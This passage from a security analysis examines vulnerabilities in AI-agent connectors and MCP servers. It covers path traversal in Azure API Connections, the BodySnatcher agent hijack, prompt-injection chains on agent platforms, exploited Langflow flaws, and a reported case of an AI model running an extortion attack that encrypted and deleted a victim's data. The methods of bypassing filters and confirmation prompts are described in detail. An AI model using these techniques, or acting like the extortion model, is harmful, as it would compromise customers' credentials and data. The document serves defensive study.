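The third step protects one customer from another. The gateway makes the exchange only for callers on the connection's access list, which includes the workflow by default (Gulbrandsrud, 2025, *Azure's Weakest Link*). When Gulbrandsrud called the gateway directly with his own account, it rejected the call because he was not on the list, even though the connection was his.

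### A caller with rights to every connection

Azure Resource Manager, the interface through which customers create and manage Azure resources, can also call the gateway, though the diagram doesn't show this. An undocumented function named `DynamicInvoke` let a customer with at least Contributor rights over a connection perform an action on it through the Resource Manager. The Resource Manager then called the gateway with its own token instead of the customer's.

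Gulbrandsrud suspected that this token worked for every connection on the gateway. If so, the access list would no longer keep customers apart, and the gateway would use whichever login the request's address pointed to. The Resource Manager built that address from the connector type, the connection's identifier and the action. It took the first two from the customer's own connection, but the customer could influence the text of the action.

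Web addresses, like folder paths on a computer, can contain an instruction to go up one level. Gulbrandsrud created a connector in his own tenant with an action that accepted any text. He entered enough of these instructions to remove his own connection from the address, followed by the name of a connection in a different tenant. When software simplified the address, only the other connection remained. The gateway accepted the Resource Manager's token, used the other tenant's stored login and returned a secret from that tenant's Key Vault.

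Security researchers call this kind of error path traversal. Gulbrandsrud wrote his own connector for convenience, but any existing connector with a free-text field in its address would also have worked, so a ban on custom connectors would not have stopped the attack.

Vectra AI describes the case as a confused deputy that works across tenants. The Resource Manager acts for every Azure customer, whereas Hardy's compiler damaged the files of the company that ran it.

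### What an attacker needed and could reach

An outsider could easily meet the requirement for Contributor rights. Attackers needed those rights only over their own connection, and anyone who opens an Azure account has them over the resources in it. The victim did not have to click on anything or misconfigure a setting.

The identifier of the victim's connection was harder to obtain. These identifiers are long strings of characters, and Gulbrandsrud found no way to extract them from the gateway. But Azure does not treat them as secret, so they often appear in the logs of automated software builds, and people sometimes post them on public forums. An attacker could therefore have used any connection whose identifier they had found, but could not choose any company they liked and break in. Gulbrandsrud's summary, that anyone could compromise any connection worldwide, omits this condition.

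The gateway address in one of his examples also includes an Azure region, Norway East, so Microsoft may run a separate gateway for each region. Separate gateways would have provided little protection, because an attacker could presumably have created a connection in the victim's region.

The damage then depended on the stored login's permissions, which Gulbrandsrud expects to be broad in most cases. A connection gets the access of the person who signs in to create it, which in a company is often considerable. He also guesses that few companies limit the keys they store in connections, which is plausible, but he offers no figures.

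Most connections give access to a single service, so controlling one falls far short of controlling a tenant. The main exception is a connection to Azure Resource Manager. NetSPI's *Escalating from Logic App Contributor to Root Owner in Azure* describes an October 2021 security test in which the tester had Contributor rights over such a connection. The tester could use the connection to assign roles as the person whose login it held. Microsoft had intended to limit these assignments to one resource group, but the tester used a path traversal to bypass the limit and become Owner of the entire tenant.

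That attack stayed inside one tenant. If an administrator in another company had created a similar connection, an attacker using Gulbrandsrud's flaw might have been able to take over that company's tenant in the same way.

### Microsoft's repairs, in order

Gulbrandsrud reported the first flaw on 7 April 2025. Microsoft confirmed it three days later and had fixed it after about a week. The fix made `DynamicInvoke` reject text containing the sequence for going up a path level, whether plain or in some encoded forms. Gulbrandsrud thought other ways of writing the sequence would probably get through, and when he published his findings in August, he encouraged readers to look for one.

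Gulbrandsrud says he never got past the filter but found a way around it. He created a Standard logic app, which runs on its own machine, then logged in to that machine and copied Microsoft's code. The code included the new filter and three more functions like `DynamicInvoke` that he could not find mentioned anywhere else. He did not know whether the Resource Manager ran this copy of the code, but it accepted calls to the extra functions.

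The filter covered only `DynamicInvoke`. Gulbrandsrud could still change the address through another function, `DynamicList`, and run any query on a database in another tenant. His example adds a row to a table, so an attacker could have altered data as well as read it. A timestamp in the example corresponds to 10 December 2025, about eight months after the first repair.

Gulbrandsrud reported only `DynamicList`, hoping that Microsoft would again fix a single function and he could report the other two separately. This is hard to justify, because he assumed that those two had the same weakness, and other customers would have remained at risk. A programme that pays for each finding gives researchers a reason to report related flaws separately.

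Microsoft blocked all the extra functions instead. This fix was better than the first because it also covered functions nobody had reported. But Gulbrandsrud saw no sign of any other change, and he expects the functions to be vulnerable again if Microsoft reopens them.

He then turned to Logic Apps itself, looking for a route that did not use these functions. Consumption logic apps run alongside other customers' workflows and create one version of API Connection. Standard logic apps create a newer version through slightly different steps. Neither the filter on `DynamicInvoke` nor the block on the other functions applies to a route that starts with the logic app. Each later finding gave an attacker the same abilities as the first.

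### Filtering the text or narrowing the permission

The repairs to the `Dynamic` functions restricted what callers could send to the Resource Manager but did not change what its token could do at the gateway. As long as that token works for every customer's connections, any new way to alter the address lets an attacker cross into another tenant. A filter can prevent this only if it recognises every form of the forbidden text in every function that accepts it.

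With a narrower permission, an attacker would gain almost nothing even when the filter fails. If the Resource Manager called the gateway with a token valid only for the customer's own connection, an attacker could still alter the address, and the request would reach the gateway. But the gateway would refuse to exchange the token, as it did when Gulbrandsrud called it with his own account.

Microsoft was right to start with a filter that blocked the known attack. Customers' secrets were exposed, and Microsoft could deploy a filter in about a week, whereas changing the Resource Manager's token might have broken other products that depend on it. It is harder to defend leaving the permission unchanged after a second report showed that the filter was not enough.

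In October 2026, Gulbrandsrud still described input checks as "the only thing stopping exploitation". He based this on the code he had copied and the service's responses, so Microsoft may have made changes he could not see. But his August 2025 prediction that the first fix would not be enough was correct.

Researchers had found cross-tenant flaws in Microsoft's connectors before. Nick Landers of NetSPI found one in the connectors of Power Platform, Microsoft's low-code product family. NetSPI had been using some of those connectors from Logic Apps. Tenable's *Unauthorized Access to Cross-Tenant Applications in Microsoft Power Platform* (2023) describes another flaw, in the hosts that run custom connectors' code. Insufficient access control on those hosts exposed some applications and secrets belonging to other customers.

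The flaw Tenable found was a missing access check, not an altered path, so a better path filter would not have prevented it. When many customers' connectors depend on the same service, even an ordinary mistake can expose one customer to another. Microsoft is unlikely to give up sharing, because it makes such services cheap and easy to run. Narrow permissions inside the shared service are therefore especially important.

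### The bounties and the search for victims

Microsoft paid $40,000 for the first report. Gulbrandsrud says the bounties for the findings in his October post, *Five Full Cross-Tenant Compromises*, totaled $200,000. That is five times the first bounty, which suggests that Microsoft considered the later findings as serious as the first.

As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published its own account of these flaws, so the dates and the description of the fixes come from Gulbrandsrud. The bounties show that Microsoft accepted his findings.

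There is no public evidence that anyone attacked a customer this way. In August 2025, days after Gulbrandsrud's post, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned that it had "observed a critical vulnerability" in API Connections. The warning describes what attackers could do but does not report an attack.

The absence of known victims is weak evidence that there were none, because an attack would have been hard to notice. The victim's database would have recorded its usual login through the usual gateway. The suspicious request would have gone to the Resource Manager and named the attacker's own connection, so any record a customer could see would presumably have been in the attacker's tenant. Microsoft runs both the Resource Manager and the gateway, so it is in the best position to search for past attacks.

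The UAE Cyber Security Council advised customers to replace their secrets and monitor their connections. Replacing a secret makes sense if an attacker could have read it through a connection, as with the contents of a Key Vault. Replacing the login stored in the connection itself would have helped much less, because the attacker never saw that login and, while the flaw was open, the gateway would have used the new one for the attacker too.

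A separate flaw, in the similarly named Azure API Management, did have victims. Zorz (2026), in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*, reports that attackers used it to steal credentials from gateways that customers had set up for their own services on the older "Classic" versions of API Management. The victims included the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi. Microsoft identified the flaw on 18 November and fixed it the next day.

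Microsoft uses the same product for the gateway behind API Connections, but Zorz reports no link between the incident and Gulbrandsrud's findings. The advice to customers also differs. Those affected in November have to replace the credentials stored in their gateways, because the attackers may have copies that still work.

### Agents that use these connections

The reports on API Connections do not test AI agents. Gulbrandsrud sent his requests to the Resource Manager himself, with no model involved. But Microsoft now offers Logic Apps connectors, or very similar ones, to agents in several products:

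| Product | How an agent uses the connectors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Apps as an MCP server | A developer turns connector actions or whole workflows into MCP tools | Microsoft |
| Copilot Studio | The agent calls an MCP server built with Logic Apps | Microsoft |
| Agents inside Logic Apps | The agent uses ready-made MCP connectors for services such as Salesforce and GitHub, with shared connections | Microsoft |
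| Connector Namespace | The agent calls connector actions as MCP tools through stored connections | Microsoft |

Microsoft Foundry is another of these products. DivSwa (2025) announced in *Public Preview* that Foundry agents could use any Logic Apps connector as an MCP tool.

Microsoft's *Create and register MCP servers in API Center* describes an ordinary workflow that closely resembles this one. The developer chooses from more than 1,400 connectors, selects the actions to offer as tools, and signs in to create a connection. By default, the model writes the arguments for each call, but the developer can set an argument's value in advance.

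These documents do not establish that every such call passes through the gateway that Gulbrandsrud studied. Logic Apps also has built-in connectors, which may work differently. According to Microsoft's *Run MCP tools as the signed-in user*, the service that runs Connector Namespace's connections appears in Entra ID as "Azure API Connections". This suggests shared infrastructure, but it does not show that Connector Namespace ever had the flaws.

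If an agent's tool depends on an API Connection, a flaw of this kind bypasses the agent. The attacker uses the login behind the tool without sending the agent a message. A filter on the model's input, an approval prompt or a login on the MCP server would not stop the attack, and the agent's logs would contain nothing unusual.

An attacker who controls only the agent's output is in a weaker position. On the normal route, the logic app calls the gateway with its own token, which works only for connections that list the app as a permitted caller. If a planted instruction made the model name another company's connection, the gateway should reject the call. Gulbrandsrud's later findings involving Logic Apps are a good reason to test this before relying on it.

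Zenity's *Bypassing Tenant Isolation in Microsoft Power Platform* describes a different cross-tenant flaw in Copilot Studio. An agent or workflow could send requests to another tenant even when the company had turned on a setting meant to prevent this, as long as the request included a valid token for the other tenant. The flaw could help someone move data out of a company, but it did not give them another customer's stored login.

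The way a developer sets up an agent's connection affects how much a cross-tenant flaw would expose. In Connector Namespace, all callers share one connection by default, and that connection can reach everything its owner can. Microsoft says that an agent with one shared connection to everything "isn't going to production". It recommends on-behalf-of access, which creates a separate connection for each user.

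With separate connections, an attacker who learned one identifier would get one employee's access instead of the owner's. But the service still stores each employee's login for later calls, so an attacker with a list of identifiers could use those logins one after another. The provider must therefore still keep customers apart, even with on-behalf-of access.

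## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The attacks in the five groups of cases go through much the same stages, although the flaws range from a missing login to a badly checked web address and the affected products share little code. Looking at each stage separately is useful because researchers often demonstrate some stages and assume the rest.

### The chain of conditions

A request to a connector can give an attacker control of cloud resources when five conditions hold:

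1. Access: the attacker can reach the connector, either directly or through text that the model reads.
2. Control: the attacker decides the value of an argument or a setting.
3. Effect: the connector turns that value into running code, a network request to a destination of the attacker's choice, or an ordinary operation on the wrong resource.
4. Credentials: the attacker can copy the credentials behind the connector, or make the connector use them.
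5. Extra rights: those credentials allow something that the attacker could not already do.

When one condition isn't met, the attacker usually gets much less. For example, Sonrai Security found that a caller with two AWS permissions could run commands in AgentCore's default Code Interpreter. The AWS command-line program installed there had no credentials, so the caller gained no access to the cloud account. Zenity Labs's AgentCorruption series covers the last two conditions separately, with one part on stealing the credentials and another on what the default role allowed.

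An attacker who copies the credentials has more freedom than one who can only make the service use them, as in the Azure API Connections case. Google's Dialogflow CX fits the chain least well because the attacker could take over other chatbots' conversations without any useful cloud credentials.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Access | Control | Effect | Credentials | Extra rights | Model needed? | Boundary crossed |
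|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure MCP Server, MCPwned | Network, no login | Azure CLI arguments | File write, then running code | Secret copied from the host | The server identity's roles | No | Outsider to host |
| Azure MCP Server, CVE-2026-26118 | Network, some authorisation | Resource identifier | Request to the attacker's address | Possibly a managed identity token | Roles beyond the caller's own | No | Caller to connector identity |
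| Command fields on agent platforms, including LiteLLM | Web form or API, sometimes without a login | Command in the settings | Running code | Keys and tokens on the host | Whatever those keys allow | No | Platform user to host |
| Windsurf code editor | Web page that the agent reads | Command in the settings | Running code | The developer's own logins | The developer's permissions | Yes | Outsider to developer's machine |
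| Langflow, October flaws | Network, no login | Not published | Running code | Keys and tokens on the host | Whatever those keys allow | No | Outsider to host |
| Google's MCP Toolbox | Direct call or prompt | Part of a web address | Request to an internal address | None shown | Reach into the internal network | No | Caller to internal network |
| JPMorgan's documentation server | Tool call | Web address | Request to any address | None reported | None reported | No | Caller to the server's network |
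| AgentCore, AgentCorruption | Public chat | Tool arguments, through the model | Request to the metadata service | Temporary credentials, copied | Other agents in the region | Yes | One agent to others |
| AgentCore, "Agent God Mode" | An agent the attacker already controls | Calls made with the agent's role | Ordinary AWS operations | The agent's role | Other agents' data and interpreters | No | One agent to others |
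| AgentCore, shell commands | AWS login with one permission | Shell command | Running code | Temporary credentials, copied | Roles beyond the employee's own | No | Employee to agent |
| AgentCore SDK | Text that reaches the package installer | Package name | Running code in a sandbox | The interpreter's role, if it has one | Whatever that role allows | No | Outsider to sandbox |
| Dialogflow CX | Editing rights on one chatbot | Python code | Altered shared file | A Google token with few privileges | Other chatbots' conversations | No | One chatbot to others |
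| Azure API Connections | Any Azure account | Text of an action | Operation on the wrong connection | Another customer's login, used in place | Everything that login allows | No | One customer to another |

Only AgentCorruption and the Windsurf attack needed a model, so a company that tests only whether its model refuses malicious requests would miss most of the flaws in the table. Prompt injection still matters, because it may be the only way to reach a connector that accepts no outside connections.

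In AgentCore's default role, Dialogflow CX and API Connections, the provider's design gave attackers access they shouldn't have had. For the Azure MCP Server and Langflow, any extra rights depend on the roles and keys each customer chose, so two companies running the same vulnerable version of either product could suffer very different losses.

Of the cases in the table, only the API Connections flaws let an attacker cross into another customer's tenant. None of the researchers demonstrated control of a whole tenant.

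### How much privilege an attacker gains

The privilege gained is the set of permissions that the connector identity has and the attacker did not already have:

privilege gained = connector identity's permissions − attacker's existing permissions

A permission here means one operation on one resource, such as deleting machines in a particular subscription. The attacker's permissions elsewhere don't affect the result. In API Connections, for example, an attacker normally had no rights in the victim's tenant and so gained everything the stored login allowed.

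An example shows how the choice of identity changes the result. Suppose a company has 60 Azure subscriptions. Its connector can write to 40 of them, and one employee can write to 2 of those 40. An administrator can write to all 60. The table shows how many more subscriptions each attacker could write to through the connector.

| Attacker | Write access before the attack | Gain under a shared identity | Gain under on-behalf-of access |
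|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| An outsider who steers the employee's agent | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| An outsider who steers the administrator's agent | 0 | 40 | 60 |

On-behalf-of access removes the employee's gain completely and reduces that of an outsider who tricks the employee's agent. It doesn't help when the outsider tricks the administrator's agent. In this example it makes the damage worse, because the connector is no longer limited to its own 40 subscriptions. (This assumes that the connector can use all of the administrator's permissions.)

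On-behalf-of access is still the better choice for most companies. Under the shared identity, an outsider can reach 40 subscriptions by tricking anyone's agent, even an intern's. With on-behalf-of access, the outsider has to find an administrator who is using the agent.

The figures in the last column are also for an attacker who controls only the agent's requests. An attacker who can run code on the connector's host could collect the token of every user who calls it. If ten users each had access to two different subscriptions, the attacker could gradually gain access to all 20.

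The number of subscriptions is a rough measure of harm, since two that run a company's payment system may matter more than 38 that contain tests. It also leaves out anything an attacker gains besides cloud permissions, such as a position inside the company's network or the ability to send false results to other users' agents.

### BodySnatcher, a case from another platform

A flaw in ServiceNow's platform, which large organisations use for IT support and other internal work, is a useful check on the chain because it involved neither MCP nor a cloud provider's connector. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, reported the flaw to ServiceNow in October 2025. It became public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, or "BodySnatcher".

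The flaw was in how outside programs connected to ServiceNow's chatbot and, later, its AI agents. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow had given the new agent connections the same secret in every customer's installation. Anyone with that secret could link to a user's account by supplying the user's email address, without a password or a second login step. With an administrator's email address, an outsider could act as that administrator.

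Costello considered the risk from these two mistakes alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could send messages in another person's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The worst use he describes is a deceptive message to a human support worker.

The flaw became far more serious when Costello found an internal workflow that let the same interface run AI agents. It could run any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one the customer had not made available in a chat channel. An example agent supplied with ServiceNow's AI software could create records in any table. Costello had it create a new user with the administrator role. He then set a password through the normal reset page and logged in with full access to the platform.

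The agent also supplied the new user's internal identifier, which Costello needed to assign the role but couldn't see because the agent's replies were hidden from him. He told the agent to create the user and assign the role in one instruction, so it could use the identifier of the user it had just created. With an ordinary programming interface, he would have had to find the identifier himself.

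The agent's tool asked for confirmation before creating each record. Costello couldn't see those prompts either, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval. This supports the earlier doubt about confirmation prompts in the Azure MCP Server.

This case fits most of the chain, since the attacker could reach the interface, controlled the email address and the instruction, and triggered an ordinary operation that created an administrator. An outsider with no account gained administrator rights over one customer's platform, which is closer to a complete takeover than anything researchers demonstrated in the cases in the table.

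The measure of privilege gained needs a small change, though, and should start with the permissions of whichever identity the call runs under. The agent had no shared connector identity. It acted with the permissions of the calling user, much as in on-behalf-of access, and the attacker chose that user. On-behalf-of access therefore depends on a login that reliably establishes who is calling.

In its advisory, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation*, ServiceNow confirms that an outsider could impersonate a user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) contains ServiceNow's description and severity score of 9.3 but doesn't explain the agent's part in the attack, and the evidence for that is Costello's demonstration.

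AppOmni and MITRE agree that ServiceNow fixed its hosted service in October 2025, but they differ slightly on the affected versions. AppOmni's list for the Now Assist AI Agents application starts at 5.0.24, while MITRE's starts at 5.0.26. Organisations that run the software themselves should use the wider range. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) describes the attack as creating an AI agent with extra privileges, whereas Costello used an existing agent to create a user.

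### Whether these are old flaws with a new label

In its article on AgentCorruption, KIberblick writes that the only new part of the attack is that a sentence in a chat can start it. The rest follows a pattern that cloud teams have known for years. Most of the other cases are even less new, because the attacker didn't need a chat at all.

This objection has considerable merit. Command injection, SSRF, path traversal, confused deputies and overly broad roles all predate AI agents. ServiceNow classified BodySnatcher as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a general category of software weakness. Many of the fixes were also familiar, such as LiteLLM's role check and quoting package names in the AgentCore SDK.

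*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) argues that many weaknesses in MCP systems come from the architecture rather than from isolated programming errors. It sorts attacks by the part of the system that could stop each one first, then compares the result with existing defences. Most defences concentrated on tools, with gaps in the host application, the network transport and the supply chain.

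Rostamzadeh and colleagues classified attacks by where someone could block them, not by how often they occur or succeed. Their classification is useful evidence of where defences are missing, but it can't establish whether architecture or ordinary carelessness causes more real flaws.

We can also test the objection by imagining each case without the agent. The API Connections flaws would be unchanged, because Gulbrandsrud didn't use an agent. LiteLLM's command field would be just as dangerous in any other web application. But the AgentCorruption attack couldn't start, because a stranger can't make a conventional program with fixed functions fetch its own credentials by asking it to. BodySnatcher would only let an attacker send messages in someone else's name.

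Those two attacks were possible partly because an agent's model writes the arguments for tool calls. In a conventional program, a developer decides which operation to call and how user input fits into it. An agent's model selects both at run time, based on whatever text it has read. Gaire and colleagues point out that a traditional firewall can't assess the intent behind a tool call, and a model's safety filter can't detect the call's later effects.

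Developers also give agents more general tools, because they can't predict every task a user will request. The Azure MCP Server's command-line tool, the web tool in Zenity's test agent and ServiceNow's record tool all had this flexibility. A conventional form for ordering a laptop would normally write only to the table of orders, so an attacker who misused it couldn't create an administrator.

The agent's identity then needs permissions for all those tasks. SANS, a security training organisation, gives the example of an agent that needs to read a database for one task and change a software deployment system for the next. A fixed role that allows both gives the agent more access than it needs for either task. An administrator could create a separate identity for every task, but a single broad role is much less work.

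These features are not unique to agents. Build servers, which compile and test software, have long run arbitrary commands under powerful accounts, but developers normally write those commands. An agent with similar tools and permissions may take its tool arguments from a customer's chat message or a stranger's document, which lets people exploit old flaws they previously had no way to reach.

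## How many connectors are exposed and what attackers have done

Researchers tend to publish the most serious flaws they find, so a security team can't use the cases above to estimate how common such flaws are. Three studies from July, September and October 2026 examined large numbers of MCP servers and reported very different rates. Evidence about real attacks comes from other sources, many of them companies that run decoy servers, and most of it concerns one product, Langflow.

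### A scan of servers on the internet

Padilla searched for MCP servers in eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries, MCP directories and search engines for internet-connected devices. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July, Padilla confirmed 640 servers by starting an MCP session with each. A program then tested 414 of them for nine types of weakness. Padilla checked the strongest results by hand and reported 68 flaws to the servers' maintainers.

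Of the tested servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, the login standard on which MCP's authorisation rules are based. Not all of these were open to anyone, because some required a fixed token or an API key. Either can protect a server well if it is hard to guess, but Padilla found tokens that were predictable or even empty. Only one round counted the servers that offered tools without any credential, and there were 106 out of 464 (23%).

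The sample is also biased towards open servers. Padilla's program did not test servers that answered its first request with a login error, so a well-protected server had little chance of being among the 414. The share of all internet-facing servers without OAuth is therefore probably lower than 91.8%.

Padilla also counted 687 "tool instances" that offered to run shell commands without a login. An instance is one tool on one server, so one server could account for many of them. Padilla identified these tools from their listings and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Some may run commands in a sandbox without credentials, as AgentCore's default Code Interpreter does. Others may be as dangerous as the Azure CLI tool that Simon used, but the count doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

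One of the published flaws is a server-side request forgery (SSRF) in epwforge, a document-processing server with a tool that fetched any address. When Padilla gave the tool the address of the AWS metadata service, the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla concluded from this delay that the server could reach the metadata service and that its cloud credentials were accessible.

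The tool should have refused the address, so the flaw is real. But the delay of almost twelve seconds doesn't show that anything answered. A metadata service normally replies within milliseconds, so this looks more like a request that timed out. For ethical reasons, Padilla didn't retrieve the response, which would have shown whether anything answered.

Outsiders can't check most of the other findings either. When Padilla wrote, 49 of the 68 advisories were still under a 90-day embargo to give maintainers time to fix the flaws.

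The set of exposed servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, perhaps because many were experiments on free or cheap hosting. Servers that Padilla rated critical were less likely to disappear (9 of 41). Censys, an internet-scanning company, had found about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May, so the 640 servers may be only about 3% of the total, and they are not a random sample.

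### Two studies of the software

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, used a program to search the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. The search, which did not run any of the code, found at least one high-severity pattern in 11.1% of servers. One of the 31 patterns makes a server accept connections on every network address, as Microsoft's May 2025 change did to the Azure MCP Server.

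Kraishan then checked 294 of the program's findings by hand, and 56% were correct. Only 7 of 42 command injection findings were correct. Correcting for these errors reduces the share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. The overall high-severity rate falls to about 7.6%, mostly network exposure without a login.

Even a correct finding doesn't mean an attacker can reach the server. The code may accept connections from anywhere while a firewall blocks them, or nobody may have installed the server. Half of the servers in the study had one star or none on GitHub, where stars are a measure of popularity. The number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings, so it was a poor guide to safety.

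Kraishan also found that an approved connector can change without its users noticing. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their network address to a different host while keeping the same registered name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but MCP doesn't notify clients of them, and a client can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 servers by running them. The researchers' program uses a tool's description to work out what the tool should refuse, such as a file outside the folder it is meant to stay in. It then calls the tool with hostile values for at least a minute. The researchers checked the program's 508 reports by hand and removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 flaws affected 343 tools on 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

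During the tests, one server deleted files outside its own folder on the researchers' machine, and another closed terminal sessions that it hadn't opened.

Most of the 253 flaws wouldn't lead an attacker to cloud credentials. In 115 cases the tool repeated hostile text in its output without making it safe, and in 58 an attacker could insert false entries into a log. Another 64 were path traversals, which might expose a stored key. Only 7 were SSRF flaws and 3 were command injection flaws.

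The selection of servers probably affected these numbers. Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records, but excluded many servers that wouldn't run without an account or a connection to another system. A connector for Azure or AWS normally needs both. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the connectors with the most valuable credentials.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Servers examined | Method | What counts as a flaw | Result |
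|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 that responded on the internet | Requests to live servers | A weakness that Padilla confirmed by hand | 68 flaws, number of servers not given |
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the official registry | Pattern search in source code | A high-severity pattern | 11.1% of servers, about 7.6% after correction |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 that ran in a laboratory | Hostile values sent to each tool | A reproducible failure to refuse unsafe input | 43% of servers |

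The populations differ so much that the rates would differ even if the methods were identical. But the method also affects the rate by itself, as Ananto and colleagues showed by running other programs on their 273 servers. A scanner from Cisco flagged 46 servers, GitHub's CodeQL flagged 95, and a code review by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 model flagged 119. The researchers' own program flagged 118, almost the same number as Claude, but only 71 servers were flagged by both.

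A fourth program, VIPER-MCP, confirmed attacks on just 11 of the servers. It looks for only three types of flaw, but it counts a successful command as an attack even on a tool meant to run commands. Ananto and colleagues counted that as normal operation.

Differing definitions probably also explain part of the disagreement about SSRF. BlueRock Security's rate was 36.7%, Kraishan's corrected estimate is just under 1%, and the 7 cases in the laboratory study affect at most 2.6% of its servers.

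A company therefore can't estimate its own risk by multiplying one of these rates by the number of connectors it runs. OX Security's untested estimate of up to 200,000 instances doesn't help with this either. The studies are more useful for showing which mistakes are common. Missing logins appear far more often than command injection, even though many of the best-known cases involve command injection.

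### Langflow in the official list of exploited flaws

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the main official record of flaws that attackers have actually used, rather than ones researchers have only demonstrated. By August 2026 this Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue contained six flaws in Langflow, according to *Same Target, Different Playbooks* by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, who work for the company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's own, broader catalogue listed twelve.

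| Langflow flaw | Added to CISA's catalogue | Type |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | Missing login on a function that runs code |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | Code injection without a login |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | Failure to check where a request comes from |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | Access to other users' workflows |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 21 July 2026 | Use of code from an untrusted source |
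| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | Code injection, combined with the automatic login |

The catalogue also sets deadlines for US federal agencies. NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists the deadline for the last of these flaws as 7 August, three days after the flaw was added to the catalogue. The catalogue entry doesn't explain what the attackers did, and Field Effect, a security company, notes that neither IBM nor CISA had published details of the attacks.

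A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it. CISA lists only flaws with a CVE number, so Simon's attack on the Azure MCP Server couldn't appear there. Flaws that a cloud provider fixes in its own service rarely appear either, because customers have nothing to install.

Security companies also put vulnerable servers online as decoys to watch attackers. VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its Langflow decoys through three of the flaws. TrendAI counted 1,180 attempts against a single Langflow function between May 2025 and July 2026. These are counts of attacks, not victims, and one automated attacker can produce thousands.

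Reiter and colleagues followed two of the attackers for several weeks. One broke in during May 2026, installed software for remote access and ran a program that took 20 seconds to collect credentials and send them to another server. The other used the decoy to mine cryptocurrency, turned off its audit log and searched for more targets. Akamai found that attackers had also added Langflow servers to botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines.

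The attacks that researchers have described in detail exploited Langflow's functions for checking code, building workflows and uploading files. They weren't attacks on MCP, but they put the same kinds of credentials at risk.

### From a Langflow server to an AWS account

In May, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attacker use a Langflow flaw to get into an AWS account in twelve minutes (Clark, 2026, *NATS-as-C2*).

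The attacker first probed the Langflow server at 09:09 and three minutes later was using CVE-2026-33017 to run code on it. The code copied the server's environment variables, which included an AWS access key and its secret. At 09:21 the attacker used the key and secret to ask AWS which account they belonged to, and AWS accepted the request.

Over the next four hours or so, the attacker called eleven AWS services. Most of the calls Clark names only request information, such as lists of storage buckets and virtual machines or the permissions attached to the key. The attacker also tried to use language models on Amazon Bedrock at the account owner's expense. Clark doesn't report that the attacker changed or deleted anything in the account, or created an administrator.

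The attacker returned to Langflow at 14:03 and tried to install a program that would search websites for more keys. These actions suggest the attacker wanted keys to use or sell and had little interest in controlling this account. Clark doesn't say whether the server belonged to a real company or was a decoy.

A different attacker was less successful in June. Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, reports that the attacker used two Langflow flaws against the same server. One let the attacker run another user's workflow and ask it to reveal API keys, but the attacker tried this only twice. The attacker focused mostly on the other flaw, CVE-2026-33017, which requires no login, and tried to download malware through it, but the download failed every time.

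*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the most destructive case, in which an AI model carried out an extortion attack after entering a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248. The model collected credentials there, then attacked a separate production server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom wouldn't have helped the victim.

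The attacker logged in to the database with an administrator's password, and Clark doesn't know where it came from. The attacker may have used the Langflow server only to launch the attack, so we can't conclude from this incident that a Langflow flaw led to the loss of a company's data. The server was probably a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there for the attacker to read.

### Attacks on MCP functions

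The exploited flaw in Flowise, CVE-2025-59528, is closer to the connector flaws that OX Security described. It is in the code that handles settings for custom MCP servers, and it lets an attacker run code. VulnCheck saw the first attack in April 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. All the activity at that point came from one IP address.

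VulnCheck also counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers online. An attacker could try any of them, but some would already have had the fix. The report does not indicate what the attacker did after running code.

Attackers also exploited nginx-ui, a web panel for managing nginx servers that supports MCP. The security blog Security Unlocked reported in April that a login bypass let them take over a server's entire configuration. An attacker with that control could redirect a website's visitors or stop the site from working. The blog calls the exploitation confirmed but names no victims and doesn't describe the evidence, so it is a weaker source than the reports on Langflow.

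### The theft of Drift's login tokens

The largest confirmed theft through an integration of this kind involved Drift, a chat assistant for company websites, but didn't exploit an MCP flaw. Drift belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift stored a login token for each connection.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google later said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the data for other credentials, including AWS access keys and passwords. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

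The damage went beyond Salesforce. On 9 August the attackers used tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as stolen.

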